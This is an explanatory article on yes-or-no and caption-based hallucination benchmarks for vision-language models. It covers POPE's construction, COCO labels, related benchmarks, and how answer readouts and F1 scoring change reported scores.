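# Yes-or-No Hallucination Benchmarks for Multimodal Models and How They Differ from Caption Evaluation

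## Two ways to test whether a model reports what an image shows

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can write a caption for a photograph, answer a question about the scene or read out the words on a sign. These models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture or give a real object the wrong colour, and these errors are written as fluently as the rest of the text. Researchers call a statement in the model's output a hallucination if the image contradicts it or does not support it.

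Researchers measure how often models hallucinate using benchmarks, which are standard sets of images and tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most take one of two forms. A discriminative benchmark restricts the model to fixed answers, such as yes or no, to questions that name what to look for ("Is there a chair in the image?"). Generative caption evaluation lets the model describe the image freely and then checks the description for false statements.

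### How a model turns an image into text

Most current vision-language models have a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder divides the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoder then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vectors capture both local details and the overall layout of the scene.

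The connector converts the patch vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model whose connector was a single matrix multiplication, H = WZ, where Z holds the image features, W is a matrix learned in training, and H is the resulting sequence of "visual tokens". Newer connectors work similarly but are slightly more complex. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Qwen3-VL is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token.

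The language model then handles the image as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just like the vector for any other token. The language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the prompt and what the model has already written.

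No step in this process checks the finished sentence against the picture. The language model uses the visual tokens, but it has also learned which words tend to appear together, and those word patterns can outweigh the visual tokens. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an older captioning system, which wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The paper compares this error with the predictions of two simpler models. The model that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the model that used only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

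### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog lying on a red couch. A table with a white cup on it stands in front of the couch. The room contains no other animal and no remote control.

Suppose an image shows a dog and a table but no cat. If a model writes that a cat is asleep beside the dog, it has produced an object hallucination, because the cat is not in the image. Writing that the dog is white when it is not is an attribute hallucination, because the object is present but the property is wrong. Writing that the dog is lying under the table when it is not is a relation hallucination, because both objects are present but the relation between them is wrong.

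Papers draw the borders between these kinds differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts wrong positions, wrong counts and calling a cat a dog as attribute errors. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, treat an object's type, number and location as object-level information, and put errors about relations between objects in a separate "scene-level" class. If a model describes a cup on a table as being on the couch, the mistake could therefore count as an attribute error in one paper and a scene-level error in the other. This makes rates for the finer categories hard to compare across papers.

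The same survey also distinguishes errors that conflict with the image from errors that conflict with general knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Object questions and caption checks mostly test for conflicts with the image.

Early work concentrated on objects, and much current work still does. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose object hallucination in captions partly because it offers the clearest ground truth, meaning the labels a benchmark treats as correct. People rarely disagree about whether an image contains a dog, even when they disagree about whether the dog is brown or tan.

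Invented objects also cause practical problems, especially for readers who cannot check the text against the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study of how visually impaired people react to automatic captions. Some of them cared more about coverage (the share of the objects in the picture that a description mentions). Others cared more about correctness, and for them an invented object is an obvious problem.

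### One image, two tests

A discriminative test on the photograph of the dog might ask, "Is there a remote control in the image?" The correct answer is no, so a model that replies "No" scores a point.

A generative test on the same photograph gives an instruction that names no object, such as "Describe this image in detail." Suppose the model writes, "A brown dog is lying on a red couch. On the table in front of it are a white cup and a remote control." The dog, couch, table and cup are correct. The remote control is an object hallucination, even though the model had just answered "no" when asked whether the photograph contained one.

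Real models do this too. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of bananas in a fruit shop. When they asked about one object at a time, the model correctly said that there was a banana but no person, apple or orange. But when they asked for a detailed description, it placed apples on the left of the image and oranges in the middle.

Kaul and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. Type I hallucinations occur in response to open-ended requests, which have a very large set of possible replies. Type II hallucinations are incorrect replies to factual questions with a fixed set of options.

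In the example, the remote control in the description is Type I, and a "Yes" to the question about it would have been Type II. The definition of Type II is slightly broader than object hallucination, because it includes a model that answers "No" when asked about the cup, even though that model has not invented anything.

In a closed question, the test designer names an object and the model answers yes or no, whereas in a description the model chooses which objects to mention. When the model describes a table in front of a couch, "remote" is a likely word to follow "a white cup and a", whether or not the image shows one. This is one plausible reason why a model can get the question right and the description wrong. Unlike with closed questions, a model can also avoid false objects in a description by mentioning very few objects, so an error rate for descriptions means little without some measure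 of how much of the image they cover.

The survey by Chen and colleagues classifies yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions as discriminative tasks, and captioning and open-ended question answering as generative tasks. Some benchmarks include both kinds.

### COCO and the need for exhaustive labels

Scoring either test requires a record of which objects are in each image. That record often comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues assembled for research on object recognition (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). Of the 27 image-to-text benchmarks in the survey's main table, 14 draw on COCO, including eight of the 12 discriminative ones.

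Lin and colleagues wanted photographs of cluttered everyday scenes rather than single objects. They searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned images that contained many other things too. The average image contains objects from 3.5 categories. The full list has 91 categories, all of which a four-year-old could easily recognise, but the 2014 release covered only 80 of them, and these 80 became the standard vocabulary for hallucination tests. The 11 omitted categories include hats and shoes, which were too numerous to outline, and mirrors, windows and doors, which were ambiguous and difficult to label. If a model adds a window to the room with the dog, we therefore can't use the COCO labels to check whether it is right.

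A test about absent objects needs labels that are exhaustive as well as correct. One annotator who spots a dog can establish that it is there, but "no remote control" is inferred from the fact that nobody marked one. If the annotators missed a remote control half hidden under a cushion, the benchmark would record a hallucination when a model correctly answered "Yes" to a question about it or mentioned it in a description. Kaul and colleagues therefore write that any proper evaluation requires knowing "with certainty, which classes are absent in an image". Human captions alone are not enough because, as Rohrbach and colleagues found, people frequently leave out objects that are in the scene.

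COCO comes fairly close to this standard. Eight crowd workers searched each image for categories in 11 broad groups, such as animals, and dragged an icon onto one example of each category they found. A category counted as present if any of the eight marked it, and later stages removed false alarms. If each worker has at least an even chance of noticing an object, the probability that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. Lin and colleagues estimated from how much additional workers improved the results that eight of them found over 99 percent of the categories present.

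With 3.5 categories per image, a miss rate of 1 percent would still leave an unlabelled object in roughly one image in thirty. Lin and colleagues also report that even their expert annotators often disagreed about whether an object was present, either because the image was ambiguous or because they understood the category differently.

### Where the tests came from

The caption test is the older of the two. In 2018, researchers usually graded automatic captions by their similarity to human-written ones. Rohrbach and colleagues showed that this could reward the wrong caption. One system described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. Another system's caption mentioned only a woman talking on a cell phone. CIDEr, a common similarity score, gave 0.87 to the caption with the bench and 0.54 to the accurate one. Rohrbach and colleagues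 proposed a metric, CHAIR, that instead checks the objects in a caption against the objects in the image.

Yes-or-no polling followed in 2023, once language models had made captions longer and more varied. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) applied CHAIR to five of the new models and found the results unstable. When they asked LLaVA to "generate a short caption", 10.5 percent of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 18.8 percent when they asked for "a brief description". CHAIR also relied on elaborate hand-written rules for finding objects in text, and nobody had adapted these to the way the new models wrote. Li and colleagues proposed POPE, a benchmark that asks models about objects directly.

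The yes-or-no format spread partly because each question has one right answer, whereas a photograph of a dog on a couch has many acceptable descriptions. Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, name this lack of a unique ground truth as a main difficulty of generative evaluation. Short answers are also easier for a program to process, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, credits the yes-or-no format with reducing "parsing noise".

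Closed questions also take little computation. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, put all 9,000 POPE questions to a compressed version of LLaVA-1.5 in 76 minutes on one consumer graphics card. CHAIR takes little computation too, since it only matches words, but more careful checks of free text usually need a second language model as a judge. In the system that Kaul and colleagues built, each judge model must answer 400,000 questions about 5,000 descriptions for a single wording of the question. If the judge is a commercial product, its owner can also change or withdraw it. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) leaves out every task that needs a paid judge to keep its results reproducible.

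Both tests remain in use, often in the same paper. *SDCD* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations, uses POPE as its core benchmark and adds CHAIR on 500 images to cover open-ended descriptions.

On the narrowest reading, a good score on closed questions means that the model usually gives the right answer when asked about a common object in an ordinary photograph, and even that depends on the choice of questions, the labels and the scoring. The evidence conflicts on whether a good score also means that the model's descriptions will contain few false objects. Li and colleagues found that the yes-or-no answers of two models agreed closely with their captions, while Kaul and colleagues, who compared 11 models, concluded that the two types of hallucination are "disconnected". The claim that a high-scoring model is honest about what it sees goes further still, and requires some account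 of what honesty would mean for a system that denies the remote control is there in one reply and describes it in the next.

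## How yes-or-no object questions are built

POPE stands for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, because the test polls a model about one object at a time. It has become a standard benchmark for object hallucination, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) note in *RePOPE*. Later yes-or-no tests are often based on its design or described by how they differ from it.

### From labelled photographs to 3,000 questions

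Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 images with more than three labelled objects from COCO's validation set. (Neuhaus and Hein give the cut-off as at least three, the minimum the method needs.) For each image, Li and colleagues wrote one question about each of three labelled objects, with "yes" as the correct answer, and one about each of three COCO categories not among the labels, with "no" as the correct answer. This gave 3,000 questions, half positive and half negative.

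Every question puts the name of an object into the same sentence, "Is there a ___ in the image?" In the sample file that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) published with their code, one question asks whether a photograph contains a person (yes), and another asks whether the same photograph contains a refrigerator (no).

Li and colleagues also tried three other wordings on LLaVA, including "Can you see a ___ in the image?". Its main score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 out of 100, which they took as evidence that the format is stable. But LLaVA answered "yes" to over 95 percent of the questions with the standard wording, and a model that says yes to nearly everything will get nearly the same score however the question is phrased. The result is therefore weak evidence about how wording affects a model whose answers depend on the image.

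### Three rules for choosing an absent object

An image with four labelled objects has 76 absent ones to choose from, and some of them are much harder to rule out than others. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three rules for picking the absent objects:

- The random rule draws three absent objects by chance.
- The popular rule takes the three absent objects that appear in the most images across the dataset.
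- The adversarial rule ranks objects by how often they appear together with the objects that are in the image, and takes the top three absent ones.

Each rule produces its own set of 3,000 questions, known as a split.

The photograph of the brown dog on the red couch might have the labels dog, couch, cup and dining table. The positive questions could then ask about the dog, couch and cup. The table below lists six of the absent objects, with made-up counts for a set of 500 images.

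| Absent object | Images that contain it | Images that contain it along with a dog, couch, cup or dining table |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 250 | 90 |
| Chair | 120 | 85 |
| Car | 90 | 10 |
| Remote control | 30 | 25 |
| Zebra | 12 | 0 |
| Toaster | 4 | 3 |

If these six were the only candidates, the random rule might pick the zebra, the toaster and the car. The popular rule would pick the person, the chair and the car, which have the highest numbers in the middle column. The adversarial rule would use the right-hand column and pick the person, the chair and the remote control.

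The popular rule doesn't take the scene in the photograph into account, so it can produce a question about a car in a living room. The adversarial rule is more likely to produce a question about something that would fit the scene. The two rules can select the same objects, as they do here with the person and the chair, because very common objects tend to appear alongside most other objects.

The counts depend on which images the tester includes. Li and colleagues describe the popular objects as the most frequent in the whole dataset, but their code saves the frequencies for the selected images. Anyone who builds a new version from different images may therefore ask about different objects.

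All three splits use the same positive questions, so any difference between a model's results on the three splits comes from the absent objects. The full set of 9,000 COCO questions contains 1,500 positive questions that each appear three times and 4,500 negative ones, so it has at most 6,000 different questions.

Neuhaus and Hein's results for 17 models show how large that difference can be. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, answered "yes" to 1,402 of the 1,500 positive questions in every split. It also answered "yes" to 60 of the 1,500 negative questions in the random split, 229 in the popular split and 361 in the adversarial split. All 17 models gave the fewest false "yes" answers in the random split and the most in the adversarial one. (Some of these answers were in fact correct, because the COCO annotators had missed the object.)

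### Why the rules favour common objects

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial rules on mistakes models made in captions. They suspected that models tend to hallucinate objects that were common in their training data and objects that often appear alongside those in the image. If a model was trained on many pictures of a laptop with a mouse and a keyboard, its caption might include all three when only the laptop is there.

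To check this, they collected captions of COCO images from four models: mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4. They then measured how many of the invented objects were among the k most frequent objects in COCO, using a "hit ratio":

HR@k = (1/n) × Σ Hit@k(i) / Hallucinated(i)

Here n is the number of images, Hallucinated(i) is the number of invented objects in the caption of image i, and Hit@k(i) is how many of those are among the k most frequent objects. If a caption invents a person, a chair and a toaster, and only the person and the chair are among the ten most frequent, the caption contributes 2/3.

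For k = 10, the ratio ranged from 0.42 for MultiModal-GPT to 0.55 for mPLUG-Owl, so about half of the objects these models hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in COCO. An even spread across COCO's 80 categories would have given about 0.125. The 30 most frequent objects accounted for 67 to 75 percent of the hallucinated objects.

The pattern was similar for objects that often appear together. Li and colleagues ranked other objects by how often they appear in images with a dining table, and the top ten made up 56 to 66 percent of the invented objects. The range was 52 to 59 percent for images with a chair and 60 to 76 percent for images with a car.

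These figures are better evidence for the choice of questions than for the explanation. Most of the training examples for these models were built from COCO images, so the models may have learned patterns specific to COCO. But people and chairs are common in most photograph collections, and the models' language components were also trained on a lot of text about them. The hit ratio can't separate these causes. It was also measured on four models from 2023, and newer models may invent different objects.

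### Labels from a segmentation tool, and two more sources of images

Most photographs don't come with object labels, so Li and colleagues built a second version of POPE using SEEM, a segmentation tool that divides an image into regions and names what each region shows. Every object that SEEM finds counts as present, and the tester chooses objects for the negative questions from those SEEM doesn't find. Testers can therefore build a POPE test from any set of photographs.

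Li and colleagues compared the two versions on COCO. With SEEM's labels, InstructBLIP still did best, followed by MiniGPT-4 and then LLaVA, and the adversarial split was still the hardest, but scores were often lower. MiniGPT-4's main score on the adversarial split fell from 71.4 with human labels to 62.7 with SEEM's. Li and colleagues think this is because SEEM divides images more finely, which makes the questions harder. Labeling errors could have a similar effect, since an object that SEEM misses can become a negative question with the wrong answer, and the lower score doesn't show which explanation is right.

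Li and colleagues also used SEEM to build questions for images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. Both datasets have their own questions about the images, and A-OKVQA's require knowledge of the world, but POPE uses only the images. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) points out that a POPE score on A-OKVQA still measures whether the model can tell which objects are present, not whether it can answer A-OKVQA's knowledge questions.

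The full set has 3 × 500 × 6 × 3 = 27,000 questions, since each of the three sources supplies 500 images and each image gets six questions under each of three rules. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) used the full set to test a method for reducing hallucinations, and more recent papers such as *Watch Closely* (2025) also use it. Others use only the COCO questions. A "POPE score" can therefore refer to 3,000, 9,000 or 27,000 questions, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set.

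### Questions about more than presence

POPE only asks whether an object is there, so a model that gets attributes or relations wrong can still answer every POPE question correctly.

Five later benchmarks kept the yes-or-no answer but changed the questions or images. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) added questions about the properties of objects. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used paired questions, *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used edited images, and *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) put misleading text before the question. The examples in the table are invented but follow each benchmark's format. All except the HallusionBench example refer to the photograph of the dog.

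| Benchmark | Example question | Correct answer | Error that POPE cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | "Does the dog run in this image?" | No | The object is present, but its state, number or action is wrong |
| AMBER | "Is there direct contact between the dog and the cup in this image?" | No | Both objects are present, but the relation between them is wrong |
| H-POPE | "Is the dog red in the image?" | No | The model gives one object the colour, material or shape of another |
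| MME | "Is there one cup on the table?" and "Are there two cups on the table?" | Yes, then no | The model gives the same answer to both, or miscounts |
| HallusionBench | "Is Delaware farther north than Arizona on this map?", with a normal map and then with the two states swapped | Yes, then no | The model answers from memory and ignores the image |
| PhD | "A remote control lies beside the cup. Is there a remote control in the image?" | No | The model believes the text over the image |

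#### AMBER and H-POPE: properties and relations

Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images with clearly defined objects. They took the images from the test sets of public datasets and from free image libraries to reduce the chance that models had already trained on them. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background ones such as the floor, and recorded true properties alongside false ones. For a dog lying down, they marked "lie" as the correct action and "run" as the incorrect one. A template then turns "run" into a question whose answer is "no".

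POPE picks absent objects by counting, while AMBER's annotators looked at each image and listed missing objects that a model might well imagine. AMBER's questions about whether an object is present come from this list, so the correct answer is "no".

The results suggest that AMBER's property questions detect errors that its object questions miss. LLaVA-1.5 correctly said "no" to 71.5 percent of the questions about absent objects, but to only 51.0 percent of those about false properties. The object questions alone would therefore overstate how reliably the model rejects false statements. AMBER's relation questions are much narrower. They cover only whether two objects touch, so they can't show, for example, whether a model confuses left and right.

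H-POPE extends POPE more directly by adding follow-up questions about whether the objects that are present have a certain colour, material or shape. Pham and Schott choose false properties using versions of POPE's three rules, plus a fourth that takes a property from another object in the same image. In their example, the image shows a road sign and a green tree, and the question is whether the road sign is green. A model that detects something green but not its location will answer "yes". POPE's questions can't detect this mistake because they only test whether objects are present, and both the sign and the tree are.

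With randomly chosen objects and properties, InstructBLIP answered 85.8 percent of the object questions and 72.2 percent of the property questions correctly. With borrowed properties, its accuracy on the property questions fell to 64.1 percent. Pham and Schott describe borrowed properties as the most challenging setting for all three models they tested, but their results show a clear difference only for InstructBLIP. LLaVA did about as badly with false properties that often occur with the object as it did with borrowed ones.

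Properties are also harder to label than objects. In one of Pham and Schott's examples, a fence is labeled as both iron and metal. When asked whether the fence was iron, the model answered that it was metal. The benchmark counted this as a wrong "no", though a person might well have given the same answer.

#### MME: two questions about the same image

MME has 14 subtasks, from counting objects to translating text. Each image has two manually written questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and both end with "Please answer yes or no." Fu and colleagues count correct answers and also the images for which a model gets both questions right. Random guessing would get 50 percent of the questions right, but both questions right for only 25 percent of the images.

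The pairs make it easy to spot a model that is not using the image. On the counting subtask, mPLUG-Owl answered exactly half of the questions correctly but never got both right for the same image. It must therefore have gotten exactly one of the two right for every image, which means it gave the same answer to both. POPE also balances positive and negative questions, but they are about different objects, so it has no such direct check for each image.

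MME also shows how much a test of presence alone can miss. Otter, another early model, correctly answered 98.3 percent of the questions about whether an object was present, but only 58.3 percent of the counting questions. Each of these subtasks has only 30 images and 60 questions, so a single answer changes the result by 1.7 percentage points.

#### HallusionBench: the same question about an edited image

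A model can sometimes answer a question about an image without using the image. It may have learned from its training text that Delaware is farther north than Arizona, so a correct answer about an ordinary map doesn't show whether the model used the map.

Guan and colleagues therefore asked the same question under different conditions. HallusionBench has 1,129 questions and 346 images, of which 181 are edited versions of the other 165. The editors flipped images, hid parts of them, and changed colours, objects or text. For charts, tables and maps, Guan and colleagues also asked some questions with no image. In one case, GPT-4V correctly answered a question about Delaware's location without a map. It then gave the same answer, which was now wrong, when shown a map on which an editor had swapped Delaware and Arizona.

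Guan and colleagues use such pairs to sort errors by cause. If a model is right about the original and repeats its answer for the edited version, they call the error a "language hallucination", meaning that the model relied on what it had learned earlier. If the model misjudges the original, they call the error a "visual illusion". The distinction is useful, but the labels are not certain. A model that tried to read the edited map but missed the swap would also repeat its answer.

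The edits made the test much harder for the models of the time. According to human graders, GPT-4V answered 68 percent of all questions correctly, but only 38 percent of those about edited images. POPE uses unedited photographs and never asks the same question about two versions of a scene.

#### PhD: misleading text before the question

Liu and colleagues criticise how POPE chooses absent objects. Because people and cars often appear together in COCO, POPE may include a question about a car for any photograph of a person, even if nothing in the picture looks like one. To find false answers that suit the particular image, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches a picture. For a photograph of a black motorcycle, CLIP ranked "red" as the best match among the wrong colours, so the question is whether the motorcycle is red. People then replaced the unsuitable choices, which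 made up 8.5 percent of those for object questions.

PhD asks each of these questions in three ways. In the plain version, the question stands alone. In the "inaccurate context" version, a passage in the style of a news report or web article comes before the question and mentions the false object or property without stating outright that it is in the image. In the "incorrect context" version, the passage does state this outright. The image, the question and the correct answer stay the same, so if a model answers correctly in the plain version and wrongly after the passage, the passage is the likely cause.

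POPE's prompts contain only a picture and a question. When people ask a model about a picture, they usually add a description, a document or an assumption, any of which can be mistaken. A high POPE score therefore doesn't show that a model will correct a user who is wrong about the photograph.

PhD has a separate set of 750 AI-generated images that contradict common sense, such as blocks of ice in volcanic lava. As with HallusionBench's edited images, a model can't rely on what is usually true. In total, PhD has 102,564 questions about objects, properties, positions, numbers and the emotions that an image shows. The correct answer is "yes" for half of them.

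### What the tester decides in advance

Each of these benchmarks can only find errors involving the objects the tester chose. For an image with four labelled objects, each POPE split includes questions about three of the 76 absent ones, or roughly 4 percent, so it will not reveal a model's tendency to invent any of the others. AMBER widens the range from 80 kinds of object to 337, as Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, but the list is still fixed before the model receives the image.

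Naming the object in the question can make the task easier, because the model only has to check for one thing, but it can also make the task harder by putting a false idea into the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect this is one reason models so often answered "yes" to AMBER's questions about things that weren't there.

Finally, the tester decides how many of the correct answers are "yes". Most of COCO's 80 object categories are absent from any one image, so if POPE asked about all of them, a model could score about 96 percent by always answering "no". POPE avoids this by making "yes" the correct answer to half of its questions, and MME and PhD do the same.

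Because POPE balances "yes" and "no" answers, absent objects make up a far smaller share of its questions than they would if the tester chose categories at random. A model's error rate on POPE is therefore not an estimate of how often it would be wrong about an arbitrary object. Other benchmarks use a different mix. The correct answer is "yes" for roughly 42 percent of HallusionBench's questions, judging by its results for random guessing, and for none of AMBER's questions about absent objects. A model that always answers "yes" would get half of POPE right and all of those AMBER questions wrong.

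## From the model's reply to a score

When a tester asks a model whether the photograph of the dog contains a remote control, the model returns text, which must be converted to a yes or a no for the benchmark. The readout is the rule for this conversion. Changing it can move a model's POPE score by several points even though the model's replies stay the same.

### Ways to read the answer

One option is to search the reply for certain words. *eval pope*, a copy of the script that scores LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, keeps only the text before the first full stop and removes the commas. If the remaining words include "No", "no" or "not", the script records a no; otherwise it records a yes.

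A reply such as "No, there is no remote control in the image" is scored correctly. But "I cannot see a remote control" and "The picture is too dark to tell" both count as a yes, because neither contains any of the three words. "Yes, there is a cup but no saucer" counts as a no because it contains "no". Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own word matching, since models sometimes answer without using "yes" or "no".

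*ESC* (2026) uses more careful rules. It checks whether the reply starts with "yes" or "no", then looks for phrases such as "cannot see" or "there is a", and only then searches for the first "yes" or "no" anywhere in the text. These rules would handle both the "cannot" reply and the saucer example.

Testers can also ask the model for a reply that is easier to score. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) adds "Please answer yes or no" to each POPE question. Liu (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 with the instruction to answer "using a single word or phrase". The original POPE question has neither addition, so two POPE scores may come from different prompts as well as different readouts.

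Some benchmarks give the reply to another language model. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a judge model checks whether the reply has the same meaning as the expected yes or no. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) uses a model to extract the final answer because exact matching can be unreliable for long replies. The benchmark marks refusals and replies with no identifiable answer as incorrect. The LLaVA-1.5 script would usually record such replies as yes, which is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions.

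The remaining option is to use the model's token scores instead of its written reply. Before a model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, it writes the token with the highest score. A tester can compare the scores of "yes" and "no" at the start of the reply and record whichever is higher. This always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers on multiple-choice questions without images. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the option with the highest score differed from the written answer 51.4 percent of the time, and accuracy was 34.9 percent with the scores and 41.0 percent with the text.

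The method used to extract answers from a model's replies also affects scores in other kinds of test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same saved replies from one model to 1,319 maths problems. Accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent depending on the rule.

### Four outcomes and five metrics

Once each reply has become a yes or a no, the tester compares it with the benchmark's label. There are four possible outcomes.

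| | Recorded answer: yes | Recorded answer: no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Object absent | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

If the labels are right, a false positive is an object hallucination and a false negative is a missed object.

POPE reports five numbers based on these counts. The last column below uses Jayakumar and Thilak's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 3,000 adversarial questions: 1,174 true positives, 326 false negatives, 182 false positives and 1,318 true negatives.

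| Metric | Formula | Meaning | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all questions | Share of answers that are correct | 0.831 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of "yes" answers that are correct | 0.866 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of present objects that the model confirms | 0.783 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.822 |
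| Yes-rate | (TP + FP) / all questions | Share of questions answered "yes" | 0.452 |

Papers often multiply these scores by 100, so an F1 of 0.822 becomes 82.2. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their major metric, and the main scores given earlier for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are F1 scores.

The POPE paper's written definitions of precision and recall don't match its results table. The paper defines precision as the share of correct answers to questions whose answer is "yes", and recall as the same share for questions whose answer is "no". The first is normally called recall, and the second is the share of absent objects that the model correctly rejects. But the reported scores follow the standard definitions. One model answered "yes" to every adversarial question, and the table gives it a precision of 50 and a recall of 100. Under the written definitions, those numbers would have been 100 and 0,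 so the mistake is in the description, not the scores. Later papers such as *Beyond Logits* (2026) give the usual formula for precision.

That always-yes model also shows where the F1 scale really starts. On 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative questions, always answering "yes" gives 1,500 true positives and 1,500 false positives. Accuracy is 50 percent, precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

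A model can thus score 66.7 without looking at the image, by always answering "yes". Flipping a coin would give an F1 of about 50. Always answering "no" would give an F1 of 0, although its accuracy is also 50 percent and it never claims that an absent object is there. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information to separate the cases maximises its expected F1 by calling all of them positive. An F1 of 70 on POPE is therefore close to the bottom of the useful range.

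This asymmetry arises because true negatives don't enter F1. The formula can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so an invented object lowers the score as much as a missed one. Equal weighting is questionable for a hallucination benchmark. Jayakumar and Thilak tried lowering LLaVA-1.5's score for "yes" by a fixed amount on every adversarial question. Precision rose from 0.866 to 0.922 and recall fell from 0.783 to 0.725, which means that false positives fell from 182 to about 92. F1 dropped from 0.822 to 0.811 even though the change halved the object hallucinations.

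*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) adds two numbers that make such changes easier to see. The first is the true negative rate, TN / (TN + FP), which is the share of absent objects that the model correctly rejects. The second is how far the yes-rate is from 50 percent. In the LLaVA-1.5 example, the true negative rate is 0.879, so the false-positive rate, the share of absent objects that the model accepts, is 0.121.

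### The same replies with a different readout

Jayakumar and Thilak found the readout problem by accident. Before testing a method for reducing hallucinations, they measured LLaVA-1.5-7B without it. Their adversarial F1 of 82.21 was higher than the three published baselines they planned to compare it with, which were 81.00, 79.30 and 73.54. When they looked at the evaluation code, they found that its readout compared the scores of only two tokens, one for "yes" and one for "no".

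LLaVA-1.5's tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens, has more than one token for each answer word. For example, it has separate tokens for "yes" with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front. The prompt ends with a label that introduces the assistant's reply, so the answer comes mid-line and the model writes the form with a space. The table shows how often each form was the first token in the replies to all 9,000 POPE questions.

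| Form of the word | Token number for "yes" | Times written | Token number for "no" | Times written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no space | 3582 | 0 | 1217 | 0 |
| Capital, no space | 8241 | 0 | 3782 | 0 |
| Lower case, space in front | 4874 | 0 | 694 | 0 |
| Capital, space in front | 3869 | 3,893 | 1939 | 5,107 |

The two-token readout compared tokens 3582 and 1217, neither of which the model ever wrote. Greedy decoding does not guarantee that the higher-scoring token of the two matches the answer the model gives.

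Jayakumar and Thilak's corrected readout compares the highest score among the four "yes" tokens with the highest among the four "no" tokens. On the adversarial split, F1 was 0.7608 with two tokens and 0.8221 with eight.

The two-token readout recorded a yes every time the model wrote "Yes", but it also recorded a yes for 924 of the 1,644 adversarial questions to which the model wrote "No". Of these, 660 were about absent objects and became false positives. The other 264 were about present objects that the model had missed, so the misreading turned wrong answers into correct ones. As a result, recall rose from 0.783 to 0.959, precision fell from 0.866 to 0.631, and the yes-rate rose from 0.452 to 0.760. Someone who saw only the two-token results would conclude that LLaVA-1.5 is strongly inclined to say yes, but in this run it said no slightly more often.

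The readout misread 81 percent of the "No" replies about present objects as yes, compared with 50 percent of those about absent objects. Jayakumar and Thilak suggest that the two unused tokens may still reflect whether the model leans toward yes or no. They didn't save the individual scores, so they can't check how strong this effect is.

The error was smaller on the easier splits, at 5.37 points on the popular split and 3.16 on the random one. The two-token readout therefore exaggerated how much harder the adversarial questions are. The gap between the random and adversarial splits was 7.9 points with two tokens and 4.9 with eight.

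#### Four more models

Jayakumar and Thilak tested four other models with four readouts to find out whether the problem was specific to LLaVA-1.5. Two readouts reused LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, a third looked up the correct numbers in each model's own tokenizer, and the fourth searched the written reply for the first "yes" or "no". The table gives F1 on the adversarial split.

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | The model's own tokens | Text search |
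|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7608 | 0.8221 | 0.8221 | 0.8221 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.6667 | 0.0000 | 0.8521 | 0.8521 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.7074 | 0.8183 | 0.8183 | 0.6667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.7754 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 | 0.8001 |
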